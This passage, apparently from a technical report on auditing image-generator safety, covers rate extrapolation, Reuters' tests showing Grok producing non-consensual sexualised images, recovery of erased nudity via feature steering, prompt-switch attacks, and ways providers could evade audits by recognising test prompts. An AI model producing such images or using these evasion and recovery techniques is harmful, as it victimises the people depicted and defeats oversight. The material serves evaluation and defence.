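Suppose that the most dangerous prompt in 100 produces a harmful image with probability $10^{-3}$, and the most dangerous in 1,000 with probability $10^{-2}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. If the straight line continues, it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast probability is then $10^{-4/3}$, or 4.6 percent, for the most dangerous prompt in 10,000, and $10^{-8/9}$, or 13 percent, for the most dangerous in 100,000. An auditor whose 1,000 test prompts each produce harmful images at most 1 percent of the time could warn a provider that use with 100,000 prompts will probably include one that does so about 13 percent of the time.

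Jones and colleagues tested the method on language models with questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings for this task, 34 percent of the forecasts were too low. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

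The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as later requests, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) add that the straight line has to continue beyond the tested range and that the test must include the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures. In their example, a chat model reliably refuses forbidden requests except for a rare kind of prompt, which accounts for one in every hundred million. Ten billion real prompts would include about a hundred of this kind, but a test with a million prompts would probably include none, and then no line through the test scores could predict the failures.

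These conditions failed on real data. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts labeled "toxic" from actual conversations and predicted the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for 2,050 others, although it extrapolated to only about eight times as many prompts.

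An outside auditor who applies the method to an image service also has to generate many images from every prompt. Jones and colleagues usually computed the probability of a particular answer directly from the language model, which the auditor can't do with a picture. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, they used at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions, or at least a million in all. If every image is harmless, all the estimated probabilities are zero and there is no line to fit. The auditor could use a judge's confidence score instead, but would then be forecasting the judge's confidence and not the frequency of harm.

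Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. They expect the method to work at larger scales but have not shown this. An auditor can reasonably use it to decide where to test further or to justify doubting a provider's promise. It can't replace the three million clean images needed to support a claim that the rate is below one in a million.

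### Outside tests of Grok in early 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 of the resulting images and 50,000 user requests. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53 percent of the images. Google's Gemini model classified about 2 percent of the images as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. If Gemini misclassified 1 percent of adults as minors, those errors would account for about half of that 2 percent.

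xAI announced restrictions on 14 January 2026. X said it had blocked all users from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*. The next day, the Sunday Times' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) reported that Grok also appeared to have stopped producing such images in private, at least in some places.

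A larger test contradicted that impression. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters in the United States and the United Kingdom uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to make them sexualised or humiliating. They often added that the person had not consented. The full account, in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, gives these results:

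| Dates in January 2026 | Requests | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they said they would use the images to degrade the person. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. Grok called a request inappropriate in only seven cases. In the other cases where it did not comply, it gave no reply, returned a generic error, or produced pictures of different people. xAI did not answer detailed questions about the findings and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

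The first round of requests began on the day of the announcement, so some may have reached Grok before the restrictions took effect. The second round came two weeks later, when this was no longer a concern. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing sexualised images in such large numbers, but the chatbot still produced them on request. A single such image was enough to disprove X's promise if it covered the chatbot. The promise may have been true if it covered only public posts, but users could still get the images from the chatbot.

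The fall from 82 to 67 percent could reflect changes to the system or random variation, Reuters said, according to Dagens' *Reuters finds Grok still creates sexualised images despite curbs*. If the system had not changed, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. The samples are too small to show which explanation is right, and telling from images whether a provider has changed its system requires a different kind of test.

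The reporters chose requests that a safe system should refuse, so neither percentage is the rate at which ordinary Grok users received sexualised images. They also tested the service as a whole, so their results provide no evidence about whether any rule acted during sampling.

The dispute has since moved to regulators and courts. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) says that Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images and treats the European Commission's investigation as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that two US state attorneys general sued Musk's companies on 23 November, arguing that the companies had avoided safeguards when designing and launching Grok.

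Reuters also ran the same or nearly the same prompts through ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused to produce any images. The published account doesn't give the number of prompts for each. If it was all 98, the zero-failure bound would still allow each rival a failure rate of up to 3 percent, and the bound would apply only to requests like these. Fewer than a hundred requests were enough, however, to refute a claim that Grok no longer made such images.

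## Checking whether the constraint captures the harm

A rate test shows how often a service returns harmful images, but not why. The sampler may have failed to enforce the step constraint, or the image may have satisfied the constraint because the score the constraint uses is wrong. An auditor with white-box access can test the score separately to check the specification's claim that outputs satisfying the constraint are not harmful. The auditor can also find out what the model would generate if the constraint failed.

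### Getting the score that the sampler uses

The auditor needs the exact function that runs during sampling, which may differ from the detector named in the provider's documents. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a safeguard that builds its score in stages. The nudity detector NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service each rate the estimated clean image, and a weighted average combines the two ratings:

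$$s = \lambda\, s_{\text{nude}} + (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{mod}}$$

Decoding the image and calling an outside service at every check would be slow, so a small network called a probe learns to predict $s$ directly from the latent estimate. Han and Lee use the probe's output to decide how strongly to steer, but a provider could also use such a probe to define a safe set.

Each stage can add errors. If the two ratings run from 0 to 1 and have equal weight, a violent picture without nudity scores at most 0.5. Han and Lee's training labels count a picture as unsafe only above 0.5, so they would never count this one as unsafe. The probe was also trained on runs without the safeguard, so it may be less accurate on states that the safeguard has changed. Testing NudeNet alone would not reveal either problem.

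### Errors on finished pictures

To measure the score's errors, the auditor switches the constraint off, sends hostile but lawful prompts to the certified system, and asks people to label the pictures. The labels give the score's *miss rate* (the share of harmful pictures that it places in the safe set) and its false-alarm rate.

The certified system's own pictures are a better test set than a collection of photographs. *UnsafeBench* (2024) tested image safety classifiers on 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures in 11 categories of unsafe content. The classifiers were less effective on the AI-generated pictures, which differ from real photographs in quality, style and layout.

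The auditor also has to label pictures made with the constraint on, because the constraint changes what the sampler produces. Suppose people judge 400 of 1,000 unconstrained pictures harmful, and the score misses 40 of them. With the constraint on, the sampler leaves those 40 unchanged and corrects the other 360. If 18 of the corrected pictures are still harmful, the total is 58, which is 45% more than the 40 the auditor would expect from the miss rate.

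Such failures are a particular risk with the barrier method. Its minimal corrections can leave pictures close to the limit, where a small error in the score matters most. The corrections also follow the score's slope, as attackers do to construct pictures that fool a classifier without changing what people see.

### Errors on unfinished pictures

A step constraint has to score pictures that are still partly noise. In *FlowGuard*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how well detectors do this, using about 4,000 prompts and nine image generators. They converted the latent state after 20 of 50 steps into a rough picture and used each detector to classify the run as harmful or not. People had labelled the test runs by looking at the finished images.

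An ordinary classifier for finished images flagged every unfinished image, so its accuracy was close to chance. FlowGuard, the researchers' detector, trained first on nearly finished images and then on noisier ones. It missed 7 to 12 percent of the harmful runs on the five generators it had trained on, and 13 to 35 percent on the other four, so an auditor can't assume that a detector's published accuracy applies to a different generator.

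The errors also vary from step to step. FlowGuard's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector, rose from 0.75 at the noisiest steps to 0.95 at the end. A version without the gradual training peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 by step 49, although the pictures were much clearer by then. The auditor should therefore measure the errors at every step where the constraint acts.

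Early states contain useful information, even if an ordinary image classifier can't use it. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) reports strong results from a detector that examines the predicted noise at the fifth step, and accuracy is only slightly higher at later steps. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) uses the denoising network's internal features from early steps, because those steps determine much of the final image even if the prompt changes afterwards.

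The estimated clean image becomes a good guide to the finished image somewhat later. Han and Lee compared the two using CLIP, a network that matches images with text. On a scale where 1 means identical features, the similarity exceeded 0.90 with 15 of 50 steps left and 0.95 with 10 left. Two images this similar overall can still differ in the detail that makes one of them harmful.

How much an early miss matters depends on the method. FlowGuard stops a run if any of a few early checks flags it, so a harmful run that passes them all goes on to produce a harmful picture. With the barrier method, an error on an early state can misdirect a correction or spoil the picture, but the claim that the picture meets the specification depends on the score's errors at the end of sampling.

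### Harmful pictures that satisfy the constraint

Average error rates can hide rare but serious failures, so the auditor should also search for pictures that satisfy the constraint but that people judge harmful. A program can adjust the prompt or the initial noise to raise an independent judge's harm rating while keeping the constraint score acceptable. People then have to check the pictures it finds, because the judge will have rated some harmless ones as harmful.

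Han and Lee's attack experiment suggests another way to search. They started each run with a safe prompt and switched to a matching sexual prompt when 35, 25 or 15 of the 50 steps remained. At the switch, they also added a small disturbance to the latent state, calculated to make the result more explicit. Their safeguard worked least well against the latest switch because it had only 15 steps left to correct the picture. Users of a hosted service can't normally do this, but an auditor can use it to check whether a score responds to harm that appears late.

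Reviewers will disagree about some pictures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of unsafe content is often subjective and suggest using several annotators. At least two people should therefore judge each candidate separately, using the contract's definition of harm, and the auditor should report how often they disagree.

### Groups and styles missing from the labels

The score can have a low average miss rate and still perform badly on one group of pictures. Suppose a test set contains 950 harmful photographs and 50 harmful drawings, and the score misses 2 percent of the photographs and half of the drawings. It misses 44 of the 1,000 pictures, or 4.4 percent, but a user who asks for harmful drawings would get past it about half the time.

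The auditor should repeat the test for different skin tones, body types, art styles and cultural settings, as well as for each kind of harm in the contract. Each group needs enough pictures of its own, because even a score that flags all 60 harmful drawings in a test could still miss as many as 5 percent of harmful drawings in general.

Han and Lee's results show how much a safeguard's performance can vary by subject. On adversarial prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard they tested reduced the share of inappropriate images from 44 to 12 percent for sexual content and from 60 to 25 percent for shocking content. These figures measure the safeguard as a whole, so they don't show whether the score or the steering caused the difference between subjects.

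### What the model could draw without the constraint

The constraint will still miss some hostile requests, and the harm from those misses depends on what the model can generate. If the constraint fails on a share $f$ of hostile requests, and a share $g$ of those failures produce a harmful image, then the share of hostile requests that end in harm is $f \times g$. With $f$ at 1 percent, 8 requests in 1,000 end in harm if $g$ is 80 percent, and 1 in 10,000 if $g$ is 1 percent. If the model cannot generate harmful images at all, no requests end in harm, even if the constraint always fails.

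Providers try to reduce $g$ through *concept erasure*, which usually means changing the weights so that the model no longer draws a particular thing. Asking for that thing with the constraint and the filters switched off is an incomplete test, because a model that fails to draw it on request may still do so when someone prompts it differently or interferes with its internal calculations.

Auditors can look inside the model for traces of a concept, which are differences in the network's internal behaviour when the concept is present. A trace is a reason to test further, but it does not prove that the model can generate the concept, which would require some input that makes it draw a recognisable picture.

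### Looking for traces in shared models

Yuan and colleagues developed a test for traces called PAIA. It checks whether a fine-tuned model, such as a LoRA that someone has uploaded to a sharing site, has learned a particular person or character. They call this task *concept auditing*. The auditor adds noise to a few reference pictures of the concept, asks the fine-tuned model and its base model to predict that noise, and compares their errors:

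$$\Delta = \lVert \hat\varepsilon_{\text{tuned}} - \varepsilon \rVert^2 - \lVert \hat\varepsilon_{\text{base}} - \varepsilon \rVert^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise that the auditor added. If fine-tuning has taught the model the concept, its error on the reference pictures should fall relative to the base model's, so $\Delta$ should be lower for them than for unrelated pictures. An outlier detector learns the normal range from unrelated pictures and flags a concept that falls outside it.

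The auditor usually doesn't know which prompt triggers the concept, and the prompt matters most in the noisy first half of a run. PAIA therefore uses the base model's weights in the layers that connect text to image for that half, and the complete fine-tuned model for the other half. Automatic captions worked almost as well as the original prompts, and empty or random prompts did only slightly worse.

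Yuan and colleagues tested PAIA on models they had trained themselves. It was right 92 percent of the time for celebrities and about as often for cartoon characters. The best of six methods that generate and classify images reached 75 percent for celebrities and 79 percent for cartoon characters. PAIA also worked when the trigger word was unrelated to the concept.

They then tested PAIA on 690 models from the sharing site Civitai, and its accuracy ranged from 92.7 to 96.9 percent depending on the category. Many of the errors involved closely related concepts, such as characters from the same film. For the 174 celebrity models, the percentages correspond to 12 missed concepts and 9 false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is a problem when few models contain the concept. If 100 of 10,000 models had learned a certain face, PAIA would find about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 500 others.

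PAIA never generates an image, which makes it attractive for testing for content that testers are not allowed to create. But it needs reference images, and child abuse images are also illegal to possess. It also needs the base model, and because it subtracts the base model's error, it may miss anything the base model could already generate. Yuan and colleagues studied single LoRAs whose makers were not trying to hide anything, so the accuracy figures don't apply to deliberate evasion.

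PAIA's results are evidence of a trace left by training on a concept. The controlled tests judged its answers by whether a model had trained on pictures of the concept, not by whether a prompt could make the model draw a recognisable one.

### Trying to bring an erased concept back

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents SAE-Audit, a method that generates images. The method uses *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rewrite the numbers inside a model's layer as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature matches something people can recognise, such as fur or a wheel.

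To test whether a model has really lost the concept "cat", the auditor needs the weights from before and after the erasure. The audit then works as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same street. Keep the cases where the original model draws a cat and the erased model doesn't.
2. Find the three places in the original network that respond most to the change from dog to cat, and train a sparse autoencoder for each on the original model.
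3. At each place, choose the ten features that responded most consistently to cats in the original model and lost most of that response after the erasure.
4. Generate new scenes with the erased model, and add the original model's average cat response on those 30 features at every step.
5. Count how often a detector finds a cat, and compare the result with a push on randomly chosen features.

The fourth step amounts to adding a fixed list of numbers $v$ to the network's internal values $a$, with a strength $\alpha$ chosen on separate scenes:

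$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

The weights and prompts stay the same. Shi and colleagues count a concept as recovered if the detector finds it at least 20 percentage points more often with the real push than with the random one, and a statistical test also favours the real push.

The experiment combined six erasure methods with 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 67 of the 78 combinations had enough usable cases. Each audit ran twice, once for each way of choosing the three places in the network. One way compares the concept's effect with how much that effect varies, and the other compares it with the network's background activity.

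| Concepts | Combinations | Recovered (compared with variation) | Recovered (compared with background) | Recovered by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 23 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| Nudity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| All | 67 | 22 | 37 | 40 |

The last column looks better than it should because it reports the better of two results, chosen after the test. The nudity results are still worrying for anyone who relies on erasure. With the push, the detector found nudity in 48 to 77 percent of the test pictures, depending on the erasure method, compared with at most 6 percent with the random push.

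Further controls make it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. When background activity was used to choose where to push, the real push brought the concept back in 40 percent of pictures on average, compared with 4 percent for a push for the wrong concept and 2 percent for random pushes. Features that kept their response after the erasure were almost never more effective than those that lost it.

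Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they made some of their choices after seeing some test results. They therefore rebuilt one combination, cats erased with a method called UCE, and fixed every setting before generating 48 pictures of new scenes. The detector found a cat in 7 pictures with the real push and in none with the random one, which is too few to count as a recovery by their rule. The scenes were difficult, though, and even the original model produced a detectable cat in only 21. Three people also rated samples of 20 pictures for this combination and found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 pictures with the real push and in 1 with the random push.

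A small trial on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer model, was less convincing. The detector found the erased dog breed in 11 of 48 pictures with the real push, in 8 with the random push and in 6 with no push.

Some of the recoveries also showed only fragments of the concept. In several cat pictures just below the detector's threshold, fur filled the image but there was no cat. Bicycle frames sometimes covered the whole picture and replaced the person the prompt had asked for. An auditor who relies on the detector alone could mistake such fragments for evidence that the model can draw the concept.

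The push also contains information about the concept. When Shi and colleagues applied a cat push to 40 prompts for dogs, 29 of the pictures contained a cat, compared with 3 for the random push. The recoveries therefore show that an erased model can still turn an internal description of a cat into a picture, but not that it has kept such a description. Someone with a downloaded copy of the weights can supply the description this way if they also have the original model, but a customer of a hosted service can't.

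### When the search finds nothing

A failed attempt to bring a concept back rules out only the methods the auditor tried. Shi and colleagues tested SAE-Audit on three erased models, and it didn't recover Van Gogh's style from any of them. Concept Inversion, an attack that trains a new word for the model on 25 reference pictures, brought the style back in every test picture from one of those models. It recovered 56 of the 67 combinations overall.

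Monet's style was harder to recover. SAE-Audit failed on all six erased models, and so did every attack that Shi and colleagues tried with more access. But on one of the models, a cruder method that used the original model's average response, without a sparse autoencoder, produced pictures that the detector attributed to Monet 88 percent of the time. Those pictures had Monet's brushwork but not his composition, so the recovery may be only partial. Shi and colleagues conclude that a negative result is "never a certificate that the concept is gone".

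Stronger attacks have the opposite problem, because they may teach the model something new. With enough reference pictures, an auditor can train many models to draw a thing they have never seen. The auditor can check for this by running the same attack on a comparable model that never learned the concept. If the model with the erased concept needs far fewer pictures or training steps, it probably kept some knowledge of the concept.

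An auditor can also test the search by hiding a known concept in a test model and trying to recover it. If the search misses the planted concept, then finding nothing in the provider's model is weak evidence that nothing is there.

For ordinary use, the auditor can still estimate the model's remaining ability to produce harmful pictures. If 300 randomly chosen hostile prompts produce none with the constraint off, the model's success rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 1 percent, and the provider can reasonably claim that an occasional failure of the constraint would do little harm. This estimate doesn't apply to someone who searches for weaknesses or retrains the model. For such attackers, the auditor should assume that the model can draw the harmful content and hold the step constraint to the same standard as if nothing had been erased.

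## Telling from images alone whether the certified system is still running

The auditor's evidence about the score and the weights describes the certified system. The provider could switch to a different system the day after the audit, and outsiders would have only the returned images to judge by. Tests on those images can reveal many changes, including a different model or a large cut in the number of steps. They are much less likely to reveal that the provider has switched off a step constraint, because the constraint leaves most images unchanged.

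### How FARE checks an image

FARE, the detector that Yao and Juarez built to catch silent swaps, relies on faint pixel patterns that a generator leaves in its pictures, whatever they show. It works in five steps:

1. Enrolment. The auditor collects images from the certified system, 100,000 in the main experiments. FARE needs no images from other generators.
2. Training. The program cuts each image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and trains a small network to tell genuine patches from altered ones. Some of the altered patches come from blurred, noisy, compressed or cropped copies. Others contain tiny changes that the program calculates to be as hard as possible to recognise.
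3. Scoring. The network gives every patch a score, and a higher score is more suspicious. The score of the whole image is the average of its ten highest patch scores.
4. Threshold. The auditor scores another 10,000 certified images and sets the threshold according to the false-alarm rate they can accept. For a rate of 1 percent, about 100 of these images score above it.
5. Verification. The auditor later scores an image from the live service and flags it if the score is above the threshold.

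The network's first layer predicts each pixel from its neighbours and passes on only the error, which is zero wherever the colour is even. This makes the network rely on pixel patterns instead of the subject of the picture. When Yao and Juarez removed the restriction that forces the layer to work this way, detection of swaps between Stable Diffusion versions fell from 92.56 to 8.24 percent.

Averaging ten patches is a compromise between averaging all of them and using only the highest score. A 512-by-512-pixel Stable Diffusion image has 256 patches, so averaging them all could hide a trace that appears in only a few. Using only the highest score would let a single noisy patch determine the result.

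FARE relies on the provider being honest during enrolment. If the provider supplies images from a different system, FARE will learn to accept that system. An auditor with white-box access can avoid this problem by generating the enrolment images independently.

### What FARE detected

The table shows how often FARE flagged a single image after a change, with the threshold set for 1 percent false alarms. The last six rows are for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

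| What the provider changed | Images flagged |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion replaced by other generators, mostly diffusion models | 99.45% |
| One Stable Diffusion version replaced by another (average) | 92.56% |
| Version 1.4 replaced by 1.5 (the hardest pair) | 85.85% |
| Weights rounded to 6-bit numbers | 86.42% |
| Weights rounded to 4-bit numbers | 98.27% |
| Light pruning (setting the smallest weights to zero) | 87.36% |
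| Heavy pruning | 98.12% |
| 20 steps cut to 10 | 80.86% |
| 20 steps cut to 5 | 98.29% |

The best competing method caught 18.40 percent of the swaps in the first row, and another caught 18.32 percent of the version swaps. FARE is a large improvement, but it is weakest on the small changes that would most attract a provider trying to cut costs. Yao and Juarez also left out rounding to 8-bit numbers, because it is a common default and usually preserves image quality. A provider whose contract specifies 16-bit numbers might well try this rounding first.

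A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is too high to accuse a provider over one picture. At 0.1 percent, detection of version swaps fell to 62.39 percent. Averaging the scores of five images from the same system brought it back to 98.27 percent, and averaging ten brought it to 98.84 percent. Yao and Juarez have not shown that averaging helps as much in detecting compressed weights or fewer sampling steps.

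Batches also work less well if the provider replaces only some of the images. If one request in ten goes to a cheaper model, 59 percent of random batches of five contain no image from that model, and most of the others contain only one. The auditor can instead score images individually and count the flags. If 1 percent of requests go to another version of Stable Diffusion, FARE would flag about 192 of 10,000 images, instead of the 100 expected with no substitution.

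The auditor can interpret this count only if they know the false-alarm rate fairly precisely. Yao and Juarez calculate that a threshold set with 10,000 images for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent could have an actual rate anywhere from 0.048 to 0.171 percent. For a threshold set at 1 percent, the range is about 0.8 to 1.2 percent, so an honest service might average 120 flags in 10,000 images. A count of 192 would still stand out, but diverting one request in 1,000 would not raise the count enough to notice.

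### Disguised images and harmless changes

A dishonest provider could also edit its images to get them past the detector. Yao and Juarez tested such an attack on FARE, using variants of StyleGAN, an older type of generator. They gave the attacker full knowledge of FARE and let it change each pixel by up to 2.5 percent of the brightness range. The attack got 77.64 percent of previously flagged images accepted, but only 0.67 percent when they counted only edits below a strict limit on visible change. Under that strict limit, an attacker that could only submit images and see the verdict succeeded on 0.14 percent of images after 5,000 attempts per image. The auditor should therefore keep the detector secret and not assume that providers will be unwilling to degrade their images slightly.

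FARE can show that an image doesn't fit the certified system, but not why. It is trained to treat compression and resizing as breaches, so it could flag a provider that starts compressing images to save bandwidth, or one that adds a new safety filter that changes the pixels. Yao and Juarez state that FARE cannot tell a benign change from a malicious one if both have the same effect on the image. They did not test it on any commercial service.

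They also did not test removing a safety constraint. Removal would probably be hard to detect even in images the constraint would have changed, because the network, decoder and number of steps stay the same, and the pixel patterns may too. An auditor could measure this during enrolment by generating images from hostile but lawful prompts with the constraint on and off, and checking how many of the images made with it off FARE flags.

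Other methods are designed to identify a model even after small changes to it. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that make a particular model draw nearly the same picture with every seed. A model's owner can send these prompts to a suspicious service to check whether it runs a stolen copy. The fingerprint survives fine-tuning, pruning and rounding of the weights, which is useful in an ownership dispute. But for an auditor, a match shows only that the service runs the certified model or a version derived from it, possibly one without its safeguards.

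### Equality tests for language models

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer with language models, where many companies sell access to the same downloadable model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats it as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, and checks whether replies from different sources resemble each other less than replies from the same source. The measure is

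$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two replies from the trusted copy, $z$ and $z'$ two from the service, and $k$ the number of positions at which two replies have the same word or word fragment. If both sources always give the same one-word answer, $D$ is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If each always gives its own different word, $D$ is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The auditor concludes that the models differ if $D$ is larger than chance would explain.

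The test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4 percent, using about ten replies to each of 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and it flagged 11 of them. They leave image generators to future work, but the same approach should be possible with a measure of how similar two pictures are.

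In the experiment most relevant to safeguards, they briefly fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and tested it on continuations of Wikipedia articles. The test detected the change more than half the time after 42 training steps, even though the code was unrelated to the test prompts. A change to the weights tends to affect every output a little. If the same is true of image models, ordinary prompts could reveal that a provider has replaced a model whose weights suppress nudity with the original version.

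Later work has found two weaknesses in equality tests. First, a provider can mix models. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the test did no better than chance when one fifth of the replies came from a compressed version of a large model. Second, honest companies run the same model with different settings. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that hidden instructions a provider adds to each request can cause text-based tests to wrongly flag an honest provider for substitution.

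*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to solve both problems. It adjusts for differences that affect a whole batch of replies, then counts individual replies that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged at most 6.9 percent of audits for any of 26 honest services. When one tenth of replies came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was an earlier release of the claimed model, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected no substitution of one tenth of replies after the company set the test's threshold to tolerate the same variation among honest services.

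*KBF* (2026) detects model substitutions using questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions tried across 16 services and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, though by the zero-failure formula the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17 percent. Detecting a different model is also much easier than detecting the same model with a safeguard switched off.

### Why ordinary prompts cannot reveal a missing constraint

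If a provider removes a step constraint and changes nothing else, any run that the constraint would not have corrected still produces the same image. A better detector or a larger batch of such images therefore cannot reveal the removal.

The argument also puts a ceiling on what a test can achieve when the constraint acts occasionally. Let $a$ be the share of the auditor's requests on which it would change the image, and $n$ the number of requests. Imagine that a service with the constraint and one without it receive the same prompts and draw the same noise. With probability $(1-a)^n$, all $n$ images are identical, and any test must then give the same verdict on both services. Therefore

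$$P(\text{alarm without constraint}) \le P(\text{alarm with constraint}) + 1 - (1-a)^n$$

This holds even if the real services don't share their noise, because the auditor sees only one of them and the probabilities are the same whether or not the noise is shared.

A constraint might act on only one ordinary request in 100,000. An auditor who tests with 1,000 ordinary requests and accepts a 1 percent false-alarm rate would then detect its removal at most 2 percent of the time, even if a single changed image were always enough to reveal it.

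The equality tests face the same ceiling. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe a provider that answers some requests with another model:

$$\pi_{\text{service}}(y \mid x) = \big(1-q(x)\big)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + q(x)\,\pi_{\text{alt}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q(x)$ is the share of requests with that prompt that go to the alternative model. A provider that swaps models to save money needs $q(x)$ to be above zero for many typical prompts, because the savings come from those prompts. If a provider instead removes a constraint that acts only on hostile prompts, $q(x)$ is in effect zero for all other prompts, and the service matches the reference exactly on them.

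Other step constraints change ordinary images more. In Yu and Moon's tests on ordinary captions, even SLD's second-strongest setting raised the images' distance from real ones (FID) from 19.4 to 25.8. An equality test with ordinary prompts could probably detect the removal of such a safeguard. With Yu and Moon's own method, SP-Guard, FID was only 20.8, although it removed more of the unsafe images on Ring-A-Bell prompts than SLD's strongest setting. Such improvements benefit customers but make a missing safeguard harder to detect from outside.

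### Requests that activate the constraint

The auditor therefore has to send requests on which the constraint would act, but other safeguards can produce the same visible result on those requests. The table compares four services that run the same model.

| Service | Ordinary request | Hostile request |
|---|---|---|
| Working step constraint | Ordinary image | Usually a harmless image |
| No constraint; output filter refuses | Same ordinary image | Refusal if the image is harmful |
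| No constraint; output filter tries again | Same ordinary image | Harmless image, after one or more attempts |
| No constraint and no filter | Same ordinary image | Often a harmful image |

The fourth service is easy to detect. The second may show more refusals than the certified system did, if the provider reports them clearly and the prompt filter lets enough test requests through. The third is the hardest to detect. It generates an image without any constraint, checks it, and starts again with new noise if the check fails, but the customer sees only the final image.

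If the first and third services both worked perfectly and used the same definition of "unsafe", no test on the images could distinguish them. An exact version of Kim and colleagues' safe denoiser would remove unsafe images from the model's range and make all others proportionally more likely. Discarding unsafe images and trying again has the same effect. For any prompt, each image would therefore be as likely from one service as from the other.

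Real constraints are less exact, and the barrier method tends to leave corrected images close to its limit. An auditor with a copy of the certified system could look for this pattern. Response times may also help identify the third service. If one attempt in five produces a harmful image, the service needs 1.25 attempts on average, and one request in five takes at least twice as long as usual. But the provider can hide this by delaying responses.

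Whether the constraint is running matters even to a customer who doesn't care which safeguard produced a harmless picture, because without it more harmful images reach the filter and more can get through. It also matters to anyone who relies on the provider's statement that the sampler itself prevents harm.

Borderline requests are often more informative than extreme ones. Suppose the constraint keeps a nudity score below 0.3 and the output filter blocks only images above 0.6. Without the constraint, some prompts for beach or underwear photographs would produce images that score between the two limits, and the filter would let them through. If the auditor knows the score and can compute it on the returned images, even one image in that range shows something is wrong. If 200 such requests produce no images in that range, but the certified system produces 60 with its constraint off, then some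 safeguard is enforcing the lower limit. That safeguard could still be a stricter filter that generates a new image after rejecting one.

### When the provider recognises the auditor

A provider can still recognise an auditor by their prompts, even if their accounts look ordinary. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares each request with known test prompts, by exact wording or similar meaning, and sends only the matches to the genuine model. The provider could also use the genuine model more often when it notices repeated prompts. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method reliably catches a determined provider across all services.

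A provider can easily recognise equality tests that need several replies to the same prompt. Zhu and colleagues therefore send each prompt only once and use prompts that resemble ordinary conversation. They generate many replies to the same prompt on their own copy of the model and rank the service's reply among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so they check whether the ranks over many prompts depart from a uniform distribution.

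Disguising tests as normal use is much harder for a step constraint, because the prompts that activate the constraint are the ones a provider would expect from a tester. Prompts from published collections such as Ring-A-Bell are especially easy to recognise. A provider could run the constraint only on prompts that resemble these, saving computing time on all others, and still pass an audit that used them. New, unpublished wordings make the tests harder to recognise, and borderline requests look more like normal use.

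An auditor could also ask ordinary customers to forward images they have already received, since FARE needs only one image. The provider would have had no reason to treat those customers' requests differently. This is a good way to detect a swapped model, but most of the images would come from requests where the safety constraint would not have changed the result.

### Backdoors that requests cannot find

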